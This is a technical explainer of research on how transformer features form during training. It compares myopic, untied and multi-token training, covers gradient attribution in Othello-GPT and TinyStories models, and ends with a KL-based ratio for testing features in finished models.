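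Probes on a two-layer transformer detected sin(10xₙ) at position n after the first layer. They couldn't have recovered it from the input xₙ alone, because the linear correlation between the two is practically zero. The model learned to pre-cache the sine even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which leaves about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that no later target will depend on a given sine.

For natural language, where nobody knows in advance which features to look for, Wu and colleagues compare losses instead. They call a set of weights m myopic if, once m has computed all the earlier positions, no other weights would do better at the current predictions. Formally, let ℓⱼ(m, θ) be the expected loss at position j when the network uses weights m at earlier positions and θ at position j. Then m is myopic if

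θ = m minimizes Σ ℓⱼ(m, θ).

The minimization must keep m fixed for earlier positions, because otherwise it could change what they compute to help later ones, which is pre-caching. The myopia gap is the lowest loss that myopic weights can achieve minus the lowest loss that any weights can achieve. The breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts a small gap. Wu and colleagues estimated it at 0.12 for a small GPT-2 model, and found that the difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size among the larger Pythia models.

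A small gap can result from small effects or from large ones that nearly cancel. A myopic model predicts the current token better because it doesn't have to prepare for later ones, but it predicts later tokens worse without that preparation. A gap of 0.1 could come from an improvement of 0.01 and a decline of 0.11, or from an improvement of 0.5 and a decline of 0.6. In the second case, the ordinary model devotes substantial resources to later tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure the local myopia bonus, which is how far new weights, used only for the current prediction, could reduce the loss if the trained model's computation of the past stayed fixed.

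They also prove a theorem about myopic descent, which is gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms. With a suitable step size it converges to myopic weights, provided that the function Σ ℓⱼ(m, θ) meets three conditions:

- It is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.
- It is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount and so has only one minimum.
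- It is forward-biased, which means roughly that the model depends more on the weights in use at the current position than on the weights used for the past.

Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible because the past affects the current position only through attention. But transformers are not strongly convex. Swapping two non-identical neurons in an MLP, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output, so any best set of weights has an equally good alternative. The theorem gives a good reason to look for myopic weights by removing the off-diagonal terms, but it doesn't guarantee that training a real network this way will find them.

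The difference in loss between two trained models is only an estimate of the myopia gap, and can be much larger than the gap. In the version of the worked example with x₂ = 0, the weight a has no effect on any current prediction, so every value of a counts as myopic, including the best one, a = 3. The myopia gap is therefore zero by definition, but myopic descent would leave a at 0.5, with a loss of 3.125.

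Pre-caching and breadcrumbs also do not cover every way a single feature can arise. In the original example, the diagonal entry of −3 improves the prediction at position 2, so myopic descent keeps it. For h₁, the same entry is the shared part, and it makes a useless value grow. A myopic model can therefore contain features that are useless at the position where they appear, as long as they are useful at another. Wu and colleagues did not analyse this route separately.

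If predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for the same activations, separating the two jobs should help. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that takes two computation steps for each token, one to store information for later positions and one to make the prediction. At 1.7 billion parameters, its validation loss was 2.390, against 2.458 for an ordinary transformer. A control model with the extra step but no separation reached 2.410, so most of the improvement came from the extra computation. Separation mattered more on text from other sources, where it accounted for 0.095 of an improvement of 0.149. These results suggest that the two jobs compete to some extent, which a pure breadcrumbs account does not easily explain.

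### Interpreting the three parts

The direct, pre-cached and shared parts all come from next-token prediction, so when Rofin and colleagues attribute a feature to the pre-cached or shared part, they are still attributing it to that objective. Even if the C4 feature at move 20 gets nothing from the direct part, its growth during training can still be entirely due to next-token prediction, with the signal coming from predictions at other positions or through shared weights.

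The "shared" part is everything left over after removing the paths through r, which is broader than its name suggests. The prediction at move 20 draws partly on the vectors of earlier moves, so some of the signal from its own next-move loss counts as shared. The gradient on weights that only read the feature also counts as shared. If v were trainable in the worked example, its gradient of −0.75 would belong to the shared part, even though changing v does not affect h₁. A large shared part is therefore weak evidence that the network learned a feature at one position and carried it to another. Training with separate weights tests that more directly.

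The split also depends on where the researcher makes it. For h₂ in the original example, the direct part is −3, the pre-cached part is 0, and the shared part is the same −1.5 that was pre-cached for h₁. After the last layer of a transformer, the pre-cached part is always zero, because no further attention step can pass the vector to a later position. Calling the C4 feature 30% pre-cached would make no sense without naming the layer and the move.

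Finally, r contains many features, and most of the pre-cached signal at move 20 might concern squares other than C4. Rofin and colleagues' attribution method therefore follows one chosen direction at a time.

### The output layer

This signal reaches features only after passing back through the output layer, a matrix W that turns the final residual stream vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that this layer is a bottleneck. The error has one dimension per token, often far more than the residual stream has, and multiplying it by the transpose of W removes whatever the smaller space cannot carry. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the removed part had 95–99% of the length of the original gradient, and the surviving part had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.3 with the original. These figures describe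 the same loss because the two parts are at right angles. When the removed part has 95% of the original length, the surviving part has about 31%, since 0.95² + 0.31² ≈ 1. Godey and Artzi also trained models of about 2 billion parameters that differed in the rank of the output layer, which limits how many independent directions it can pass. The model with rank 4,096 needed about one-sixteenth as much training text to match the final loss of the model with rank 32.

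Whether the compression does harm is less clear. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that reducing the rank also limits which predictions a model can make. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the rank of the returning gradient alone raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the whole output layer raised it by 0.18. The part of the error that doesn't get through still trains the output layer. Murugan's models are tiny, so the effect at scale is still unknown. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) treats the bottleneck as a real problem and adds a second route for predictions and gradients.

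The proof that the three parts add up still holds, because the compressed signal is the exact gradient for the weights below the output layer. But the compression means that in a large language model, even the direct part carries only limited information about the prediction error. The Othello model doesn't have this problem, because it has only about 60 possible tokens and its residual stream has 256 dimensions.

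## Training models with part of the learning signal removed

A researcher can test whether a feature depends on the direct, pre-cached or shared signal by blocking that signal and retraining the model. Wu and colleagues introduced one such method, myopic training, to test whether language models prepare for later tokens. Rofin and colleagues added untied training, which uses different weights at different positions, and combined it with myopic training to study individual features.

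### How myopic and untied training work

In an attention step, the network multiplies each position's residual stream vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For each position, it compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then adds up the corresponding values, giving more weight to closer matches. In ordinary training, the loss at move 30 of an Othello game can therefore change how the network computes the key and value at move 20.

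Myopic training blocks the gradient from the loss at move 30 to the computation at move 20. The network runs as before, with move 30 still using the key and value from move 20, but the gradient calculation treats them as constants. Among the keys and values move 30 uses, the gradient flows only through its own. The loss at each position then adjusts the weights only to improve the computation at that position, although the update still affects every other position because they share the same weights.

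Myopic training removes the pre-cached signal at every position and layer at once, and leaves most of the direct and shared signals. It also blocks some of the shared signal. For the vector at move 20, the blocked part includes the path from the loss at move 30 back to the computation at move 10.

The location of the block also differs between the two papers. Wu and colleagues block the gradient just before the key and value matrices, so the matrices can still learn from losses at later positions how to read earlier vectors. Rofin and colleagues describe a block just after the matrices, so the matrices learn only from each position's attention to itself.

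In untied training, a researcher picks a position m and trains one set of weights for the positions before it and another for the rest. Later positions still read the keys and values that the early weights produce, so their losses still train the early weights through attention. But if the split lies between positions 20 and 40, an improvement to the computation at position 40 no longer carries over to position 20, because the two use different weights. Positions on the same side of the split still share weights, so a feature that is useful at position 5 can still spread to position 15.

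When a model is both myopic and untied, nothing after the split can affect the early weights. Rofin and colleagues compare such a model to a patient whose brain hemispheres cannot communicate.

### Tasks that reward preparation

Wu and colleagues designed a sine task that rewards a model for computing sines before it uses them. A switch determines how often the target is a sum of those sines. They trained two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences of 64 numbers, with ordinary or myopic training. The table gives the Huber loss divided by the share of positions where the switch is on. Huber loss grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

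| Switch on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of positions | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little better than the trivial one, and no better when the switch was always on. They had the same architecture as the ordinary models, so they could have represented the solution, but their training gave them no signal that led to it.

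In the ordinary models, the first layer computed only the current sine, and probes could not recover the earlier ones from its output. After the second layer, all ten earlier sines correlated with the same direction in the residual stream, which stored their sum. In the myopic models, the correlations suggest that the second layer crudely computes all ten sines at once.

Wu and colleagues found a similar result on a less artificial task, multiplication. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary model got 99% of the answers exactly right and the myopic model got 26%.

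They also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so any substantial computation at that position is for later tokens. The longer padding helped the ordinary model, which then multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, but the myopic model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 39% to 5%. The extra positions seem to have given the ordinary model more room to compute, which the myopic model was not trained to use.

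### Natural language

The effect on ordinary text was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset built from web searches. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model with no access to past context 5.33. Context therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, about 94% as much. Most of the information useful at later positions was available even without training earlier positions to prepare it, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

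A fourth, "locally myopic" model took all information about earlier positions from the frozen ordinary model. It reached 3.26, so the local myopia bonus, which measures how much preparation worsens current predictions, is only 0.02. The small difference between ordinary and myopic training is therefore unlikely to result from a large benefit and a large harm that nearly cancel.

On text from books, Wu and colleagues found that the myopic model had lower loss than the ordinarily trained model at the start of a sequence and higher loss later. We would expect this if ordinary training gives up a little accuracy early to help later predictions. However, the training passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer distances.

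Wu and colleagues tested whether larger models prepare more for later tokens, using Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each one on 10 million sequences from the Pile, a large text collection, again with ordinary or myopic training. The difference in loss between the two kinds of training grew with model size from 70 million parameters up.

These runs all began from checkpoints pretrained with no signal removed, because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. The result therefore shows that larger models lose more when the pre-cached signal is removed, but it doesn't show which features would have formed without it. The batch size also fell from 512 sequences to 64 as model size increased, so the largest model received about eight times as many updates as the smallest, each with a lower learning rate. These differences could partly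 explain why the effect appears to grow with model size.

Wu and colleagues also measured the gradient at saved checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The part that improves current predictions was consistently larger than the part that improves later ones. But size alone is a poor guide to a feature's origin, because a small gradient in a steady direction over many updates can build a feature that a larger, fluctuating one does not.

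### The Majority tasks

A difference in loss reflects everything a model has learned. Rofin and colleagues instead designed two small tasks where they knew which feature the model would need. Each sequence has ten random tokens followed by ten output tokens, all from a vocabulary of three.

In Majority, each output token is the most frequent of the first ten tokens, or one of the most frequent if there is a tie. The feature to look for is "the most frequent token so far". In Conditioned Majority, the output tokens are those that most often came directly after the token A. If the first ten tokens contain A, C, A, C, A, B, the output is C. The feature to look for here is "the preceding token is A". Neither feature helps predict the first ten tokens, because they are random.

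Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers under four conditions, with ten random seeds. The untied models switched to a different set of weights at the tenth token. The researchers then used linear probes to try to recover each feature after the first layer. In both tasks, features during the random part were hardest to recover in the models that were both myopic and untied. Restoring either blocked signal made them easier to recover.

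The table shows how often the models predicted the first output token correctly.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Majority needs only one attention step, which counts the tokens seen so far. The output positions need this count for their own predictions, so a myopic model can learn to compute it there. Because the weights are shared across positions, the model then runs the same computation during the random part.

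To solve Conditioned Majority, a model first marks each token that follows an A, then collects the marked tokens at the output. Marking a token doesn't help predict the random token after it, so the learning signal for the marks has to come back from the output through attention. Myopic training blocks that signal, and shared weights can't replace it because the marks don't help with the current prediction at any position.

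The myopic models still scored 76%, probably with a cruder strategy. For example, they could predict the most common token overall, which a single attention step can find and which is often also the token that most often follows A.

### What a blocked signal can and cannot show

In the Majority results, the feature was much weaker in the myopic untied models during the random part, although these models still chose the right output 96% of the time. Their accuracy alone would have suggested that the missing signals made little difference. Similarly, the gap of 0.12 in GPT-2 is weak evidence about any one feature, because a model can completely lose a rarely used feature with almost no effect on its average loss.

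Blocking a signal can also change the solution that the model learns. In Conditioned Majority, the preceding-token feature was easier to recover from the untied model than from the ordinary one. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients from the output positions led the ordinary model to learn a less robust shortcut. Untying also doubles the number of weights and lets each set specialize, which might have made the feature easier to recover. Under either explanation, the two models differ in more than the blocked signal.

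A myopic Othello model trained unstably and never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, and probes recovered the board from it much less accurately. The pre-cached signal may be needed to represent the squares, or the model may represent them badly because its training went badly in general. With one seed, the experiment can't separate these explanations. A researcher could separate them by comparing the myopic model with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary model that predicts moves equally well.

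Retraining large models with a signal blocked is usually too expensive, and the larger experiments from 2026 reroute the signal instead. Monea and colleagues designed a transformer that stores information and makes predictions in separate steps, and trained models with 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters from scratch. In the models with separate steps, more of the signal from later predictions reached the storage step and less of it reached the prediction step.

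Their advantage over an ordinary transformer grew with size, from 0.042 to 0.068 in validation loss, but the growth came from the extra computation. The benefit of separation itself, measured against the control model with the extra step, stayed at about 0.02 at all five sizes. The growth is therefore not evidence that preparing for later tokens matters more in larger models. This doesn't contradict the Pythia result, because myopic training measures how much preparation helps, while separation measures how much it interferes with the current prediction.

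### Models trained to predict several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction adds a signal instead of removing one. The model has several output heads, each of which predicts a different upcoming token from the context so far. With k heads, the loss at position t is

−(1/k) Σ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ), for m = 1 to k,

where pₘ is the probability that head m gives to the token m places ahead. A feature that helps predict the token three places ahead now lowers the loss at its own position, so the signal for it no longer has to come back through attention. After training, the model can generate one token at a time using only its first head. If it has a feature that an otherwise identical next-token model lacks, the architecture was not what prevented the feature from forming.

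Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared next-token and multi-token prediction on a path-finding task. The model receives a list of connections in which two paths lead out from a start node, and must write the path that reaches a given end node. Next-token models chose the right path 50% of the time, no better than guessing, however much training data they had. Models trained to predict one additional token chose it 100% of the time with 500,000 training examples.

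One known reason is that the model sees the correct earlier nodes during training, so after the first step it can follow the only available connection without planning. To remove this shortcut, Huang and colleagues tested a tree that branches at every node. Next-token models learned this task as data and model size increased, but multi-token models did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, where the model has to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% with training to predict seven tokens. On Countdown, where it has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

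They also worked out how the extra signal helps in a simplified two-layer transformer. Suppose the input lists the connections 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, then the end node 0 and the start node 3. The next node should be 6. In the solution found by multi-token training, the first layer copies the previous token into each position, so the final position holds a copy of the end node, 0, and the 0 in "6→0" holds a copy of 6. The second layer finds the 0 among the connections and outputs the 6 copied there.

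A next-token model could represent this solution too, but Huang and colleagues prove that its training initially pushes the first layer away from it. At the start, the second layer attends equally to every position, so the first layer lowers the loss by attending to positions that might hold the answer. The token just before the final position is always the end node, which is never the answer, so the first layer learns not to attend to it. The extra head has the opposite effect because its target, the token two places ahead, is the end node. In the simplified model, this head reads the first layer directly and trains it to copy the previous token.

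The proof covers a very small network whose layers learn one after the other. In a normal multi-token model, the extra heads take their input from the final layer, although Huang and colleagues saw similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer. The result matters for myopic training because nothing blocked the pre-cached signal in the next-token models. A feature can fail to form even when nothing blocks its signal, if the gradient points the wrong way early in training.

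Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) made the comparison at a larger scale in *LightMTP*, with models of 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and three to five seeds per objective. After multi-token training, probes on the last layer were generally better at predicting tokens two or more places ahead, but next-token prediction got worse. The LightMTP method reduces this decline by training the model to predict its own later activations instead of the later tokens.

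On Countdown, next-token models solved 46% of problems with new targets, compared with 57% for the best LightMTP version and 59% for the best model that predicted tokens. Czinczoll and colleagues also checked after each step whether the target was still reachable. The LightMTP models kept it reachable more often than the next-token models from the first step on, which suggests that they took later steps into account when choosing early ones.

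The probe results are harder to interpret because the extra training signal acts directly on the last layer. It may have moved existing information to where a linear probe can read it, without creating new features. Czinczoll and colleagues also tried adding a penalty that made the activations at different positions less alike. The penalty improved the probes' predictions of later tokens but made the models worse at general language tasks.

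Other evidence suggests that the objective makes less difference. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compared next-token and multi-token models about the size of the smallest GPT-3. It compressed their activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much information the prompt's codes carried about the codes for later tokens. It found no consistent difference between the objectives. On long paths, the multi-token model was more accurate (85% against 60%), and its prompt codes carried relatively more information about a second correct path that the model did not choose. On short paths, the next-token model was slightly ahead on both measures.

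A model can therefore plan better without having a better internal representation. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) makes the same point, because a model can also improve by learning a shortcut. But a single code that summarizes all the activations in a prompt is coarse and could easily miss a change as specific as the copied token in the path-finding model.

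## Measuring what built a feature during training

Blocking part of the gradient can push a network towards a different solution, so a retrained model may be a poor guide to how a feature formed in an ordinary one. Rofin and colleagues therefore also measured how far the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient each moved a feature during an ordinary training run. They call this the influence of each part. (Other methods use the same word for the effect of a single training example.)

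### The attribution method

A researcher first picks a layer, a position and a feature, such as the owner of C4 after layer 3 at move 20. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Train the model in the usual way and keep its final weights, θ*.
2. Fit a linear probe to the final model's activations at that layer and position. The probe's weights give the feature's direction, w.
3. Train the model again from the same random starting weights, with the same data in the same order, so that the second run repeats the first.
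4. At each update of the second run, calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its strength in the final model. Add up the results over the run.

The second run is necessary because nobody knows w until the first run ends. Saving every part of every gradient during the first run would also work but would take far too much disk space.

The distance still to go is the feature mismatch. If h(θ) is the residual stream vector that the network computes for some game when its weights are θ, the mismatch is

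R(θ) = ½ (w · h(θ) − w · h(θ*))².

Suppose the C4 feature has a strength of 0.2 partway through training and 0.8 in the final model, on the same game. The mismatch is then ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. The influence of a gradient part G is its inner product with the gradient of the mismatch:

I(G) = ∇R · G.

Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −ηG, which changes the mismatch by about −η × I(G). A positive influence therefore means that this part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final strength, and a negative influence means that it moved the feature away. Since the mismatch is zero at the end of the run, the influences should add up to the mismatch at the start:

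R(θ₀) ≈ η Σ [I(direct) + I(pre-cached) + I(shared)], summed over all updates.

This is a first-order approximation. It assumes the mismatch changes linearly within each update, which is accurate only if the updates are small.

In the one-weight network from the earlier worked example, the internal value h₁ equals the weight a, which starts at 0.5 and ends at 1. The starting mismatch is 0.125, and its gradient is −0.5. The direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the loss gradient are 0, −1.5 and −3, so their influences are 0, 0.75 and 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that the first update will reduce the mismatch by 0.225, which is more than the entire mismatch. The true reduction is 0.124. With a step size of 0.001, the predicted reduction is 0.00225 and the true reduction is 0.00224.

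Over a whole run of such small steps, the pre-cached part accounts for a third of the change in h₁ and the shared part for two thirds, but h₁ would still reach 1 if the pre-cached path were blocked.

Only the probe's accuracy shows that the model represents the feature. The total influence can't show this, because the final model defines the target. Even if w were random, the mismatch would start above zero and end at zero, so the total would be positive. The influences divide up the change along w, and running the same calculation on random directions would show whether that division is specific to the feature.

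The change along w can also come from something other than the model learning to track C4. If w · h was too high by the same amount in every game early in training, removing that offset would count as progress. Rotating a feature the model already had into its final direction would also count. A different random seed could lead to a different final direction, and perhaps to a different division among the three parts.

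### Adjusting for Adam

Rofin and colleagues trained their models with Adam, a common optimizer that doesn't simply follow the current gradient. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average q of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

q ← β₂q + (1 − β₂)g²

change in weight = −η m̂ / (√q̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average m splits into direct, pre-cached and shared parts because it only adds gradients together. The average q can't be split this way because it uses squared gradients, and the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares.

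Their solution is to keep a separate m for each part but divide all three by the same √q̂ + ε, calculated from the whole gradient. The three pieces then add up exactly to Adam's update. Each piece is already a step downhill, so its inner product with ∇R needs a minus sign for positive values to still mean progress. The paper's formulas omit this sign, but positive values are described as progress in its discussion of the results.

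Dividing an update exactly between its parts doesn't show what each part would have done alone. On Adam's first update, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate, η, however large the gradient is. If the direct gradient on a weight is 3 and the shared gradient is 1, the method attributes ¾η of the movement to the direct gradient and ¼η to the shared one, although either alone would have moved the weight by almost exactly η.

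The two Majority tasks offer a check on the method. In Majority, the shared part dominated the growth of the "most frequent token so far" feature at the random input positions. The direct part dominated from the tenth token on, where the model needs the feature for its next prediction. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached part built the "preceding token is A" feature in the model with separate weights for input and output, as expected. The ordinary model showed no clear pattern, which fits the suspicion that it had learned a shortcut.

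### The dispute over Othello

The main application is to the question of whether a model trained only on lists of Othello moves represents the board, which researchers have argued over since 2022. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the first such model, Othello-GPT, and found that non-linear probes recovered the board from its activations with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

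*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The original probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, but the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two because the colour of the mover's discs switches when the turn changes. Linear probes trained to predict ownership reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for colours. Always guessing the most common state for each square and move gives 62%.

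They also changed the owner of a disc in the model's activations by adding a single vector at each layer, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, against 2.72 without the intervention, so the board features affect the model's predictions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that they too learn the layout of the board.

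However, the model does not always seem to need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. This conflicts with the common description, used in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the model first updates the board and then works out the legal moves. When few empty squares are left and most of them are legal, a simpler rule may often be enough. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it probably uses more than one method.

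Tests of behaviour raised stronger doubts. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that predicting legal moves is a weak test, since different boards can allow the same next moves. The paper tests longer continuations instead. A model should allow the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board, but not after lists that lead to different boards.

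The results depended heavily on the training games. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on recognising that two lists of moves led to the same board, while one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98. On finding the continuations that separate two different boards, the championship model scored 0.27 and the other scored 1.00. When 10% of each model's moves were replaced with random legal ones, the championship model completed only 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for the other model.

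Rofin and colleagues cite a paper by Vafa and colleagues as evidence that the board representation is fragile. But Rofin's team trained its own model on random games, and Vafa's team found almost no fragility in models trained on such games.

The same 2024 paper proves that a model which always identifies exactly the legal next moves also gets every longer continuation right. A model that predicts perfectly must therefore take account of every disc that could ever matter, but it doesn't have to represent the owner of C4 at move 20, because it can work out the owner later from the list of moves. So a model could pass every test of its outputs without having a feature for a disc that is currently irrelevant.

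A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), is more relevant to such discs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games, then fine-tuned separate copies of it on 100 small datasets. Each dataset assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board. If the model relies on the board when it learns something new, it should guess the same label for new lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often guess different labels for lists that lead to different boards.

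The model distinguished different boards less well when they had the same legal moves (0.458) than when their legal moves differed (0.625). The score was also lower for boards with the same legal moves in all five architectures tested. A transformer fine-tuned the same way from random weights scored 0.843 on different boards overall, compared with 0.624 for the pretrained one, so training on next moves seems to have made some boards harder to tell apart. When models fine-tuned to reconstruct the board got it wrong, their reconstructions often still had the right legal moves.

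These tests used only openings of up to ten moves. Another experiment in the same paper supports the view that the model represents more than the legal moves. The task was to judge whether black or white had more discs, which depends on every disc on the board, including those that don't affect the next move. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

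### What built the board features

Rofin and colleagues tried to explain why a model might represent the whole board but some squares less well than others. They trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random games, with one random seed. Because the calculation takes a lot of compute, they measured influence only for the 16 central squares and only at every fourth move, from the 4th to the 56th.

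A disc again counted as useful only if flipping it would change the legal moves, so a disc with no empty square on its row, column or diagonals counted as useless. This comparison excluded empty squares.

The flip test changes one disc at a time, which probably makes some discs look less useful than they are. A move may trap discs along two lines, either of which is enough to make it legal. Flipping a disc on just one of the lines leaves the move legal, so the test can class a disc on each line as useless. But flipping both discs would make the move illegal, so a perfect predictor has to track at least one of them.

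The gap in probe performance between useful and useless squares appeared in every layer and grew with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part, summed over training. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons across rows and columns are meaningful.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
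| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useful squares, the direct part clearly helped to build the feature. For useless squares, the direct part's interval includes zero, but the pre-cached and shared parts were both positive. The midpoints of the intervals suggest that the shared part contributed most of the total for useless squares, about 6.4 out of 7.2, with 1.8 from the pre-cached part and −1.0 from the direct part. The total for useful squares is 15.6, and the difference in direct influence is large enough to account for the whole gap between the two totals.

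This would explain how a board representation can be both real and fragile. When the owner of C4 affects the next move, representing it accurately lowers the next-move loss. The model uses the same weights in positions where C4 doesn't affect the next move, so it computes the owner there too, and predicting later moves adds a smaller training signal. But the feature gets less support from training in those positions, so the model's representations of two boards are more alike when the boards differ only in discs that don't affect the next move.

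The explanation fits the 2025 fine-tuning results well, but Rofin and colleagues go further and conclude that the direct part causes the model's tendency to group boards by their legal moves. They did not run the fine-tuning test on their own model or show that the tendency disappears when the direct signal is weaker. Their account also doesn't explain why the championship model failed, since the model trained on random games had the same objective and did well.

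The table separates useful from useless squares less cleanly than it appears to. Both columns use the same probe, so they describe one direction w in two sets of situations rather than two separate features. As the paper describes the procedure, only the mismatch is calculated separately for useful and useless cases. The gradient comes from the whole batch, so a direct signal from games where C4 matters can change the feature in games where it doesn't.

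With one seed, the confidence intervals also can't reflect differences between training runs. They presumably come from variation across squares and moves, which are not independent because they all come from the same network. The direct intervals for useful and useless squares are only 0.11 apart, so somewhat wider intervals would overlap.

When the researchers plotted the influences by move, the results were noisy and changed over the course of the game. The direct part generally became less important relative to the pre-cached part later on, but the researchers say more experiments are needed to establish this.

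A signal can contribute little to a feature's growth and still be necessary for it, so the small pre-cached share is consistent with the myopic Othello model's much weaker board features.

### Children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also applied the method to language, using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They trained four-layer models with ten random seeds on 64-token excerpts, each starting at a random point in a story. Myopic models reached a loss of 3.29 and ordinary models 2.53. The ordinary models therefore gave the correct next token a little more than twice the probability that the myopic models did, on a geometric average.

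This gap of 0.76 is far larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because these models are tiny and Wu and colleagues found that the gap generally grew with size. The stricter gradient block that Rofin and colleagues used is a more likely explanation, so some of the 0.76 may arise because the model reads earlier positions less well, rather than because preparation is absent. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but the loss measures only how well a model predicts existing stories.

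They then looked at 21 features. Ten were common parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and ten were common grammatical relations, such as being the subject of a verb. The last was how far through the original story a token came, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model can't work this out from the token's position in the excerpt, since an excerpt can begin anywhere in the story. It has to infer it from the content, perhaps from the introduction of a character or signs that a problem is being resolved.

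For the grammatical features, direct influence was significantly greater than pre-cached influence in all four layers, and probes worked about equally well on myopic and ordinary models. Rofin and colleagues conclude that models can learn simple syntax without pre-caching. The probe scores support this only weakly. Many words have only one common part of speech, so a probe could often recover it from the token alone, even in an untrained network. The influence results are more informative, but they compare only the direct and pre-cached parts. The shared part may well have been important too, because grammar matters at almost every position.

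The story-position feature developed differently. Pre-cached influence was greater than direct influence in layers 2 and 3, while direct influence was greater in layer 1 and slightly greater in layer 4. An average over the whole network would have hidden these differences between layers. A plausible reason for the greater pre-cached influence in layers 2 and 3 is that knowing how far the story has progressed helps predict many later words, such as those in its ending, but only occasionally the very next one.

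Pre-caching began to contribute to this feature only partway through training, which Rofin and colleagues take as a hint that the model was developing a circuit, a group of connected computations, that used the feature. A single total for the run would not show when this happened, and it could hide opposing effects at different stages. If a signal contributed +6 early in training and −5 later, its total of +1 would look the same as that of a signal that barely affected the feature. Plotting influence over time distinguishes these cases and requires no extra training, because the second run already produces a value at every update.

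## Testing features in a finished model

Rofin and colleagues cannot train large models twice to measure influence, so they propose a substitute that needs only the finished weights. They remove a feature at one position in a text, then compare the change in the next prediction with the changes in later ones.

### The ratio Q(w)

They measure each change as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability it gives without the feature, then

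KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)).

The divergence is 0 when the two predictions agree. If the intact model gives two tokens 50% each and removing the feature changes this to 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.144. For a feature with direction w,

Q(w) = total KL divergence of later predictions / KL divergence of the next prediction.

The table shows two invented features.

| Feature | Next prediction | Second | Third | Fourth | Q(w) |
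|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.02 = 3 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1 |

Feature A mainly affects later predictions, while feature B mainly affects the next one. The text is the same with and without either feature, so later predictions can change only through attention.

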